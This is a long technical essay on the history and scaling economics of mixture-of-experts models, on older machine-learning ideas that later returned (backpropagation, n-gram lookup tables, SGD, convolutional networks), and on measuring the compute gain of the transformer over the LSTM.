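Top-k routing worked in 2017, but many of the best-known open models were still dense in 2024, including Meta's Llama, the early DeepSeek models and most of the Qwen family. One reason was unstable training. A tiny change in the scores can send a token to a different expert, so the layer's output can jump. Shazeer and colleagues hadn't found these jumps harmful, but the Switch Transformer, a 2021 Google design that uses one expert per token, needed its initial weights set differently to make training more stable.

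Communication between chips was a bigger engineering problem. Large expert layers don't fit on one chip, so developers spread the experts over many chips and have to send each token's numbers to the right ones and back. Each expert also gets less work when the gate picks a smaller share of the experts. If a batch has 1,024 tokens and the gate picks 2 of 8 experts for each token, each expert gets 256 tokens on average. If it picks 16 of 896, each expert gets about 18, and a chip spends most of its time loading weights instead of computing. Shazeer and colleagues gave each expert more tokens by pooling them from many chips, which requires fast links between the chips.

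A scaling study then cast doubt on whether the effort would pay off for very large models. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind and Google. They used six base sizes, up to 512 experts and three ways of routing. One method simply assigned experts by the token's number in the vocabulary, with nothing learned, and even that beat dense models at every size they tried. The loss L fitted this formula:

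log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

N is the number of weights one token uses, E is the number of experts (adjusted so that the benefit levels off at both ends), and the logarithms are to base 10. The benefit of more experts depends on b + c·log N, which starts negative and rises towards zero as N grows, so the benefit shrinks. For the best method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009. With 64 experts, that fit implies a loss about 11% below a dense model's at 100 million active weights, 9% at a billion and 3% at 100 billion. The benefit reaches zero at 937 billion active weights for this method and at about 85 billion for the other two.

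Clark and colleagues therefore recommended routing for any model with up to 1.3 billion active weights and hoped that more developers would adopt it. They warned that this cutoff depended heavily on how long the models trained. But later papers cited the study as showing that dense models would perform better at large scale. It's hard to tell how much the study slowed adoption, since the engineering problems would have put off many developers anyway.

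### Finer experts and longer training

The prediction that the benefit would fade depended on Clark and colleagues training every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size, and making every expert as large as the feed-forward network it replaced. A model with 937 billion active weights would have been trained on only 0.14 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 under a common rule of thumb for dense models. Extra capacity hardly helps with so little data, so routing looks useless for large models.

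Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied both. They defined granularity, G, as the width of the ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert. At G = 4, each expert is a quarter of the normal size, but there are four times as many experts and each token uses four times as many. The numbers of total and active weights stay the same, apart from a larger gate. In the earlier example with eight experts and two active, the gate can choose from 28 pairs. If each expert is split into four, the gate chooses eight of 32 experts, which allows about 10.5 million combinations.

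*The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives a simple reason why this helps. Suppose texts cover three topics in three languages. If each token can use only one expert, the model needs nine experts, one for each combination. If each token can use two smaller ones, six are enough, three for the topics and three for the languages, because the model can reuse each language expert with any topic.

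Krajewski and colleagues trained more than 100 models and fitted the same kind of formula as Merrill and colleagues did for hybrids, with granularity added:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of weights, and D is again the number of training tokens. Going from G = 1 to G = 16 shrinks the middle term, the part of the loss due to limited model size, by about 8%. The data term falls faster with D for expert models (β = 0.147) than for dense ones (0.127), so expert models gain more from long training. When Krajewski and colleagues chose size, data and granularity for the lowest loss at each compute budget, the expert models' advantage grew with scale. For a fixed number of tokens, the formula also predicts that dense models eventually outperform expert models, which explains the earlier result.

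Very fine-grained experts can slow training because the gate has to score every expert. In one small model, G = 16 trained more slowly in real time than G = 8 for this reason.

So the evidence against large expert models held for the design that Clark and colleagues tested, but not when others changed the training length and the size of the experts. A forecaster who treated the 937-billion cutoff as a property of all mixture-of-experts models would have dismissed the method that nearly all the largest open models now use. It would have helped to list what the study held fixed and ask whether a developer would hold it fixed too. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) does this for six scaling laws. Clark and colleagues' law includes model size but not the amount of data or the size of the experts.

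Krajewski and colleagues' result needs the same caution. They put the saving over dense models at 20-fold for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs and more than 40-fold at 10²⁵. Their largest model had 3.7 billion weights in total and trained on at most 130 billion tokens. By a rough calculation, that training took less than 10²⁰ FLOPs, so they extrapolated by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute to get the 40-fold figure.

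### Expert counts in 2026

Probably close to 100% of the largest open models use mixture of experts, though nobody seems to have published the exact share for leading open models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, last updated in September 2026, lists 102 models, 48 of them with at least 100 billion weights. Those 48 include the large DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, MiniMax and Qwen models, which all use mixture of experts. Dense models, such as IBM's Granite 4.1, are still common below about 35 billion weights, where the whole network fits on one or two chips.

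The number of experts has risen faster than the number that each token uses:

| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Total weights | Active weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 384 | 8 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion (3.1%) |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 896 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) |
| A.X K2 (August 2026) | 256 | 8 | 688 billion | 33 billion (4.8%) |

*Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that Moonshot went from DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts to 384 because its own experiments showed that loss fell steadily as experts were added at fixed compute. An older review had found that gains quickly diminished beyond 256. The South Korean developers of A.X K2 also added experts. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the main difference in scale from their previous model is a rise from 192 experts to 256, with the number of active weights unchanged. Both A.X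 K2 and K3 have shared experts, which process every token and so don't depend on the gate.

K3's 896 experts are narrower than the table suggests. The model compresses each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, sends the compressed version to the chosen experts, and expands their combined output again. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), which tests a similar design, shows that halving the width of an expert's input and output halves the computation and memory it needs, so a developer can go from 128 experts with 8 active to 256 with 16 active for nearly the same total. In computation and memory, K3's 16 active experts out of 896 are therefore closer to 8 out of 448 at full width.

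A model can perform well while activating only a small share of its weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model from November with 375 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active. The model came first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and multi-step tool use, although all but one of its rivals activated more weights. It was weaker on expert-level science.

### The gain over dense models

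The most useful estimate of the compute-equivalent gain comes from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models, tuning the learning rate and batch size separately for dense and expert designs. At fixed compute per token, the loss kept falling as the active share of experts shrank to 0.8%, the lowest they tried. They also found an optimal granularity, which most of Krajewski and colleagues' experiments did not. Poor load balancing moved that optimum towards larger experts.

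Tian and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicted a more than sevenfold gain in compute efficiency at 10²² FLOPs. They tested this directly by training two models on the same trillion tokens, using much more compute than the runs behind the formula. The expert model, with 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion weights active, reached a slightly lower loss than the 6.1-billion-weight dense model with about a seventh of the compute.

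By their formula, the gain grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. The gain would be about 14 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs, but nobody has trained a dense model of that size to check. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt this extrapolation. Under some conditions, adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not the exponents, in which case the gain would level off.

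These comparisons give the expert model more memory than the dense model. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, tested whether experts still help when both models have the same total weights, compute and data. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion weights and over 50 with about 7 billion. With total weights and compute equal, expert models outperformed dense ones if roughly 15% to 48% of their weights were active. The best share was about 20% at both sizes, far above K3's 3.7%. The results are compatible because Tian and colleagues let the total grow as the active share fell, while Li and colleagues kept the total fixed and so had to shrink the active part.

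The advantage was much smaller under these terms. The best 2-billion-weight expert model beat a dense model with equal compute by 0.0064 bits per character, but did worse than a dense model with 1.8 times the compute by 0.0049. Interpolating between these results, the expert model performed about as well as a dense model with 1.4 times its compute.

| Estimate | What the models share | Training compute (FLOPs) | Gain |
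|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, fitted | loss | 10²⁰ | 20 |
| Tian and colleagues, fitted | loss | 10²⁰ | about 5 |
| Tian and colleagues, tested | loss and training tokens | roughly 10²² | over 7 |
| Li and colleagues, interpolated | loss and total weights | 9 × 10²⁰ | about 1.4 |

Even the last figure relied on 4.6 times as much training text, because a model that uses less compute per token can train on more tokens for the same total compute. To equalise the data as well, Li and colleagues trained the expert models on the same text several times. The expert models still had the lower loss, but their factual knowledge got worse. At 7 billion weights, the best expert model scored 33% on the MMLU exam when trained on fresh text and 25%, the level of guessing, when trained on repeated text. A dense model with about twice the compute scored 31%. All of these scores are low, so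 the differences between them are only a rough guide, but a forecaster who expects good training text to run short should expect expert models to lose some of their advantage.

Tian and colleagues' comparison is usually closer to the decision a company faces when choosing what to build, because compute tends to be scarcer than memory. However, their factor of 7 does not apply to chip time.

Expert models usually use less of a chip's capacity than dense models do, so Li and colleagues also trained dense models with nearly twice the compute. The 2-billion-weight expert model loses its lead when compared with those.

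### Memory and serving

Skipping an expert reduces computation, but the expert must stay in memory because the next token may need it. K3's expert weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, even at about four bits each. They alone would fill 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A dense model with 104 billion weights, the number K3 uses for each token, would fit on one such chip at the same precision.

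Serving many users at once also removes part of the saving. For a single token, the chips read 16 of the 896 experts in each layer. If 256 tokens from different users are processed together and routing is even and random, about 99% of the experts get at least one token, so the chips read nearly the whole model. Each expert then processes only four or five tokens on average. A provider needs far larger batches, and therefore many customers, to use each weight it loads on many tokens.

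Kimi recommends running K3 on groups of 64 or more closely linked chips. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated 192 ways of connecting and dividing up the hardware for K3, and communication took 89.4% of the time on average. The share was higher for the three other mixture-of-experts models. The average includes some poor arrangements that no provider would choose, and the fastest arrangement was about 16 times as fast as the slowest. A developer short of arithmetic capacity, for instance because of chip export controls, therefore benefits from mixture of experts only if it can still get plenty of memory and fast links between its chips.

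## What brings an idea back, and how many never return

Mixture of experts returned after researchers found a way to send each token to a few experts and balance the load among all of them. Most revivals have had a trigger like this. It can be the arrival of a missing component, new hardware, a new bottleneck that the old method happens to relieve, or a comparison in which someone finally tunes the old method as carefully as its rival. Forecasters can watch for these triggers, but they also need to know how many ideas never came back, which histories of revivals usually leave out.

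### Multilayer networks and the missing training rule

The perceptron, the best-known early neural network, had only one layer of adjustable weights. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the machine Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, in which a 400-pixel camera fed 512 adjustable weights that drove eight outputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a book that a single layer can recognise only a limited range of patterns.

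In the simplest example, there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. A perceptron outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. With both inputs at 0, the sum is 0 and the output should be 0, so t must be at least 0. With one input at 1, the output should be 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and so greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

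A hidden layer between input and output solves this. One hidden unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second result from the first. The perceptron's rule and the delta rule could not train this layer, because both correct a unit by comparing its output with a target, and hidden units have no targets. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented a solution, backpropagation, in 1986. It required replacing the hard threshold with a smooth function, because backpropagation multiplies slopes and a threshold's slope is zero almost everywhere.

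Backpropagation had been available for at least ten years before the 1986 paper. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963 and a reinvention to 1976. Jim Olds, quoted in New Savanna's *On the relevance of intellectual history for understanding present events (AI)* (2026), also calls the 1986 paper a rediscovery. A forecaster in 1980 who read only the leading AI groups' work would have thought that nobody had invented it yet.

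The field lacked more than a training rule. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) dates the decline to about 1965, before the book appeared. Around then, one leading group switched to symbolic AI (programs that apply written rules), and Bernard Widrow's group turned to using single neurons as filters. Minsky recalled giving up on large random networks partly because they might need thousands or millions of neurons, more than he could afford. Liu estimates that by about 1985, researchers could train four-layer networks with around 10,000 weights. Backpropagation would have been much less useful on the computers of 1969.

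### Hardware and the second decline

Interest grew again after 1986, but neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. Liu dates this second decline to 1990–2010 and notes that no famous book or controversy explains it. A method can evidently be in profitable use while most leading groups ignore it. In 1996, for example, NCR built a neural network digit recogniser from Bell Labs into commercial cheque-reading machines.

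Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, had run into one likely reason as a graduate student. After hearing Hinton speak in about 1981, he and some fellow students built a small network that learned the two-input problem above. They then ran it on a real problem for two days without success and went back to symbolic methods.

Hooker explains such cases by a "hardware lottery", in which an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. The main processors of the 1980s and 1990s carried out instructions largely one after another and moved data through a narrow channel to memory. Training a deep network is mostly matrix multiplication, which needs many simple operations at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) could do this, and sales to video game players had already paid for their development. In 2012, Google researchers used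 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Neural networks also needed the right software. AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, languages designed for logic, and Hooker dates the first clearly suitable tool to 1992. Companies built specialised neural network chips around that time, but there was no consumer market to sustain them. By Hooker's count, deep networks caught on about three decades after most of their algorithmic parts were in place.

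The argument's weakness is that people can blame hardware for almost any failed idea. Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, a 2017 design for image recognition meant to cope better with rotated objects. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. That is a good reason nobody trained a huge one, but it isn't evidence that a huge one would have worked. Hooker concedes that it is hard to establish what would have happened otherwise. Deep networks, by contrast, did produce results once the hardware arrived, although Norvig also credits larger datasets and some improvements to training.

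Specialised chips probably make hardware-driven revivals rarer now. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods already in wide use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips optimised for transformers will hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. In most recent revivals, researchers have instead reshaped the old method to fit the chip. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, for example, became fast when their developers rewrote a recurrence as matrix multiplications.

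### Lookup tables and the memory bottleneck

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Claude Shannon described n-gram models of English in 1948, and in the 1970s IBM's speech recognition group trained one on a 100-million-word collection of legal documents. Such a model looks up the last word or two in a table and reads off how often each next word followed them. It has no counts for phrases missing from the table and doesn't use any earlier words. Liu quotes a 1992 paper in which researchers used a three-word model but admitted that linguistically it "seems almost moronic". Neural networks replaced these tables in the 2010s.

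The tables came back inside neural networks. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, added a module called Engram to a mixture-of-experts model. At each token, Engram does the following:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens, and also the last three, and turns each run into row numbers with a hash function, a fixed formula that scatters its inputs over a table.
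3. It reads those rows, which hold numbers learned in training, and joins them into a vector e.
4. It computes a gate between 0 and 1 from the match between e and the model's current state, multiplies the content by the gate and, after a small further adjustment, adds the result to that state.

Engram needs hashing because about 99,000 merged tokens can form nearly 10 billion pairs, far too many to give each its own row. Different pairs sometimes land on the same row, so Engram uses several hash functions. Two pairs that collide under one will rarely collide under the others. The gate handles the remaining errors, and also phrases whose usual meaning doesn't fit the context.

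This is attractive because the fast memory on the chip is a bottleneck. Experts have to stay in that memory because the model chooses them from numbers it computes along the way. Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, which are known before the layers run. The tables can therefore sit in the host computer's cheaper memory, which sends the rows over while the chip computes earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues moved a table of 100 billion parameters off the chip this way and lost less than 3% in speed. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes the module as needing a lot of storage and little compute, the reverse of what most chips offer.

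Cheng and colleagues also tested how to divide a fixed number of inactive parameters between experts and tables. Both extremes did worse than a mix, and the best models had 20–25% of these parameters in the tables. At about 10 billion total parameters and 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, this split lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5.0 points higher on a set of reasoning tasks than a pure mixture-of-experts model of equal size and compute. The score on one test of retrieving several facts from a long text rose from 84.2 to 97.0. They suggest that, with the tables, the early layers don't have to reassemble common names and phrases, and attention can be used more for distant text.

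Other developers adopted similar tables within months. *NGM* (2026) lists several designs, including LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Raschka puts at 68.5 billion and 125 billion parameters. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes Engram layers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in the same two positions as in the 27-billion-parameter model. These releases show that developers think the tables are worth including, but the controlled comparison is still the much smaller one by Cheng and colleagues.

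### Old methods with proper tuning

Some methods needed only a fairer test to come back. In 2017 researchers kept publishing recurrent designs that appeared to beat the LSTM. Gábor Melis and colleagues, in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), used an automatic search to tune both the old and new designs, and the standard LSTM came out ahead. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached the same conclusion. Its plain LSTM beat the best published perplexity by about 1 point on one standard text collection and 0.1 on another. The LSTM soon lost its lead to the transformer, which had been introduced in a paper a few weeks earlier.

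Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, lost their lead in image recognition after 2020 to transformers adapted for images. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), researchers from Meta and Berkeley trained a 2015 convolutional network with newer training methods, which alone raised its accuracy on the ImageNet test from 76.1% to 78.8%. Further changes, many copied from transformers, produced ConvNeXt, which scored 82.1%, compared with 81.3% for a leading transformer of similar size. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) then trained an older type of convolutional network on about 4 billion images. The network reached 90.4% on ImageNet, about what transformers had achieved with comparable compute.

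The most surprising case is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a training algorithm that moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, usually with momentum, which averages recent gradients. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's usual size, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as the rest. Developers train nearly all large language models with Adam or a variant of it, and researchers had reported that SGD couldn't train transformer language models at all.

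In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) tuned both methods for training a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens. They varied the batch size, the number of texts the model processes before each weight update. The table shows the resulting perplexities.

| Batch size | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
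| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

With even smaller batches and longer training, SGD slightly outperformed Adam in a 410-million-parameter model with batches of 8 texts and in a 1-billion-parameter model with batches of 16. The larger model's run took 850,000 updates and five days on one chip. SGD needed high momentum and carefully chosen learning rates to get this result, but no new algorithm.

This doesn't make SGD a practical substitute for Adam in large runs. Developers use large batches so that thousands of chips can share the work of each update, but Srećković and colleagues found that SGD gains almost nothing per update from a larger batch. Training on 15 trillion tokens at the batch size of the 1-billion-parameter run would take about 900 million updates, or nearly three years at ten per second. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, also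 found that larger batches favour Adam in language, image, genetic and graph data. Adam overtook SGD at much larger batches for images, which fits SGD's long success with them.

### How long the ideas waited

The next table lists the main revivals in the history so far. "Return" means the first strong result against a leading method, which often came years before wide use. The lag is the time from the first statement of the idea to its return.

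| Idea | First stated | Out of favour | Return | Lag (years) | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1958 | 1969–1986 | 1986 | 28 | Missing component: training rule for hidden layers |
| Deep networks with backpropagation | 1986 | mid-1990s–2012 | 2012 | 26 | Hardware |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 1990s–2017 | 2017 | 26 | Missing component: top-k routing |
| Fast weights with the delta rule | 1991 | 1990s–2025 | 2025 | 34 | Missing component: parallel algorithm |
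| LSTM | 1997 | 2017–2025 | 2025 | 28 | Missing component: parallel training |
| State-space models | 1960 | new to the field | 2023 | 63 | Missing component: input-dependent parameters |
| N-gram tables | 1948 | 2010s–2026 | 2026 | 78 | Bottleneck: chip memory |
| Convolution for images | 1982 | 2020–2022 | 2022 | 40 | Fair tuning |
| SGD for language models | 1951 | 2017–2025 | 2025, small batches only | 74 | Fair tuning |

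Many of these dates are debatable. The delta rule is from 1960, which would make the fourth lag 65 years. SGD and convolution have long lags mainly because they are old methods that stayed in use for decades, so the time they spent out of favour is more informative. Most cases also had more than one trigger. For instance, mixture of experts needed fast links between chips as well as routing.

A bigger problem is survivorship bias. If five of the ideas that researchers set aside in 1990 returned, the table would list the same five whether they had set aside ten or 100. The table also leaves out ideas that have yet to return, so it probably understates how long a return typically takes. An idea dropped in 2020 can appear only if it came back within six years.

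### Ideas that haven't returned

Capsule networks are one example of an idea that has not come back. Another is layer-by-layer pretraining with Boltzmann machines, which Hinton and others used from 2006 to train deep networks. Each layer first learned to model the output of the layer below, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network. Researchers dropped the layer-by-layer stage once better starting weights, simpler activation functions and more labelled data made it unnecessary, and nothing since has made it useful again for large language models. Neural Turing machines, introduced in 2014, gave a network a separate memory that it could read from and write to. They were hard to train, and leading language models don't use them, although the way they read memory by similarity is closely related to attention.

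Individual failures like these don't give a rate. To estimate one, a forecaster needs a list of ideas drawn up before the outcomes were known. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) provides such a list. The group at Google re-implemented many proposed changes to the transformer and tested them with the same data and settings, in models with roughly 223 million parameters. The results table has 51 rows besides the baseline, and most of the changes didn't help.

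The counting rule here is that a row succeeded if most open models with at least 100 billion weights released in 2026 use that change. By this rule four rows succeeded:

- SwiGLU, a feed-forward layer in which one transformed copy of the input acts as a gate on another
- RMS normalisation, a simpler way to keep the numbers in a layer at a steady scale
- separate weight tables for reading tokens in and writing them out
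- mixture of experts

That is 4 of 51, or 8%. All four had a lower final loss than the baseline in the 2021 test.

| Final loss in the 2021 test | Rows | Standard in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the baseline | 15 | 4 |
| Equal or higher | 36 | 0 |

So a controlled test at small scale was quite informative about which ideas would fail. It was less informative about which would succeed, since 11 of the 15 improvements didn't become standard either. (The loss for separate token tables was only 0.004 below the baseline, which could be noise.)

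The 8% depends heavily on how one counts. Seven of the rows are versions of one proposal, the Synthesizer, and four just change the number of layers. Grouping related rows leaves 21 distinct ideas, of which four succeeded, or 19%. The models in the test had separate parts for reading and writing, unlike most language models in 2026, so matching the rows to current practice takes some judgement. Narang and colleagues also picked ideas that were already well known, which should raise the rate, while a majority rule should lower it by leaving out changes that are useful in a few models. Developers also copy each other, so the four successes aren't independent.

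The count also measures adoption rather than revival, because most of these ideas were only a few years old in 2021. The relevant group for revival is the 17 ideas that didn't become standard, and two of them show signs of returning. One is product key memory, a lookup layer that achieved a lower loss than the baseline but ran at a fourteenth of its speed in an inefficient implementation. Engram fills a similar role but finds rows differently. The other is the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, as does Ouro-Thinking, a small open model in Raschka's gallery. If both count as revivals, the rate is about 12% over five years, but it is zero if an idea has to become standard to count.

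A newer test had similar results. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried 19 later changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Two gave improvements that held up after a strict correction for the number of tests, but one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The other, a version of attention that sets small weights to exactly zero, raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

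But good ideas can also fail this kind of test. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every change. Hyper-connections, which carry several parallel streams of information between layers, lowered accuracy by 2 points, and the larger model then failed to train with them. Yet Cheng and colleagues use a constrained version of hyper-connections as their default design. So failing a test with shared settings is evidence against the version tested, but not against every design based on the same idea.

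### Late recognition in science generally

Citation researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes unnoticed for years and is later widely cited. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) measured how common these are among 22 million papers from more than a century. They scored each paper by drawing a straight line from its citation count in its first year to the count in its peak year, then adding up how far each year's count fell below the line, with less weight for years with many citations. A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the next scores 90, while one whose yearly count starts at zero and rises by two each year scores 0.

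Most papers scored low, and higher scores became steadily rarer, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. In a model that shuffled the citations of physics papers at random, the highest score was 30, while one real physics paper scored 1,722. Many sleeping beauties took more than 50 years to become influential, and the most extreme ones often did so in a different field, as state-space models did. Ke and colleagues conclude that late recognition isn't exceptional, but this describes the shape of the distribution and doesn't mean that a neglected paper is likely to be rediscovered.

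Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports that for papers with almost no citations, the chance of an awakening falls quickly as the sleep gets longer, but that the length of the sleep matters less for papers that kept a modest number of citations. Citations are a poor measure of whether a method works, since people also cite papers for historical reasons. Still, it seems reasonable to give better odds of returning to a set-aside method that kept some users, as the LSTM and convolution did, than to one that nobody has used for 20 years.

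### Whether it is still the same idea

A sceptic could object that many revived ideas share little more than a name with the originals. The neural networks of 1986 had a training rule and smooth units that the perceptron lacked. Much of ConvNeXt's design came from its rival. Cheng and colleagues say that n-gram tables complement a modern model only if properly designed, and their design relies on hashing, gating and a network that already processes context. An n-gram table from the 1970s would not have helped a developer who needed to save chip memory. If the new parts account for most of the benefit, the old idea wasn't a ready substitute, and the lags in the table partly measure how long the new parts took to invent.

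The objection is right about several cases, but not all. SGD, an existing algorithm, matched Adam when given better settings. In 2017 the LSTM beat newer recurrent designs in much the same way. Both methods had been available throughout, but no one had been willing to fund a careful test.

For the other cases, a more useful measure than the age of the idea is the time since its last necessary part became available:

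| Idea | Last necessary part | Available | Return | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer networks | Backpropagation | 1976 or earlier | 1986 | 10 or more |
| Deep networks | GPUs running neural networks | about 2004 | 2012 | about 8 |
| Fast weights with the delta rule | Parallel training algorithm | 2024 | 2025 | about 1 |
| N-gram tables | Hashed tables of learned vectors | 2017 | 2026 | about 9 |

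These waits are much shorter than the lags of 26 to 78 years, and they are more useful to a forecaster because they measure how long a method was usable before anyone used it well. A forced switch might go faster, as with state-space models. But the last necessary part is easy to name only in hindsight. In 2019 nobody could have said with confidence what DeltaNet or n-gram tables still needed, or whether anyone would find it. A set-aside method with a known missing part is therefore a research bet with an uncertain date, while one that needs only tuning and engineering is already a latent substitute.

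## Measuring what it would cost to lose a technique

A set-aside method that needs only tuning and engineering can replace a leading one, but it takes more compute to get the same performance. This difference is usually measured as the compute-equivalent gain, which depends on the amount of compute and on which older method is used for comparison. Depending on those two choices, the estimated delay from losing the transformer ranges from roughly zero to about five years.

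### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C). If training a model with the older method takes C operations, the newer method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). A statement like "seven times more efficient" gives f(C) for one value of C.

The function is easiest to see on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical, both on logarithmic scales. The loss plotted excludes the part that no model can remove, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. Each method appears as a roughly straight line that slopes down, and the gain is the horizontal distance between two lines. If the lines are parallel, the distance is the same everywhere and the gain is scale-independent. If the newer method's line is steeper, the distance widens to the right and the gain is scale-dependent.

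The table gives the operations that three invented methods need to reach the same losses.

| Loss above the minimum | Older method | Method X (parallel line) | Method Y (steeper line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ |
| 1 | 10²² | 5 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ |

Method X has a gain of 2 in every row. Method Y has gains of 10, 100 and 1,000, so someone who tested it only in the first row would underestimate its gain in the third row by a factor of 100.

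In symbols, suppose the older method's loss is A·C^(−a) and the newer method's is B·C^(−b). Setting the two equal, with C/f(C) operations for the newer method, gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

The power of C is zero when the slopes a and b are equal, and positive when the newer method is steeper.

Because C stands for the older method's compute, anyone forecasting the loss of a technique has to read the gain f(C) at the amount of compute the older method would need, not at the amount the developer has been using. Suppose a developer trains a model with method Y on 10¹⁹ operations and then has to give the method up. The gain f(10¹⁹) is 100, but the older method needs 10²² operations to match that model, which is 1,000 times as many. If the lines are parallel, the gain is the same at both amounts.

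### The transformer against the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs on the same web text: an LSTM based on a strong 2017 recipe, an early transformer and a modern one. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Kimi K3 uses about 3,600 times as many parameters per token as the largest of these models had in total. The final experiments took three days on eight chips.

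They fitted a line to the best results of each design. The slope was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so the two transformer lines are almost parallel and the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 2.5. Extending the lines gives a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations.

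The figure of 352 probably understates the 2023 gap. It is for a transformer whose developers followed advice from 2020 to spend most extra compute on a bigger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the model and its training data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction added another factor of 3.7 by 2023. Their LSTM line already assumes a good balance between the two, so the gap between equally well-balanced models is 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300.

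The fitted lines give nearly the same answer. The early transformer's line, 74.9·C^(−0.089), reaches a loss of 0.81 above the minimum at 1.3 × 10²² operations. The LSTM's line, 39.7·C^(−0.067), gets there at about 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is 1,400 times as many. (The published slopes are rounded, which could easily account for the difference.)

All the other innovations in the study, including mixture of experts, add a factor of only 2.6, for a total gain of 3,360. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer, a gain of 352, has a natural logarithm of 5.86, which is 72% of the total's 8.12.

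The effects of the smaller innovations also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues undid them one at a time in a small transformer, moving the normalisation step raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, replacing the Adam optimiser with SGD raised it by 1.67, and going back to an older way of encoding word order raised it by 1.44. If the effects multiplied, undoing four such changes together would have raised it by a factor of 3.55, but it rose by a factor of only 1.33. They compare undoing a single change to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T. A forecaster who multiplies separate estimates will therefore tend to overstate the effect of losing several techniques at once.

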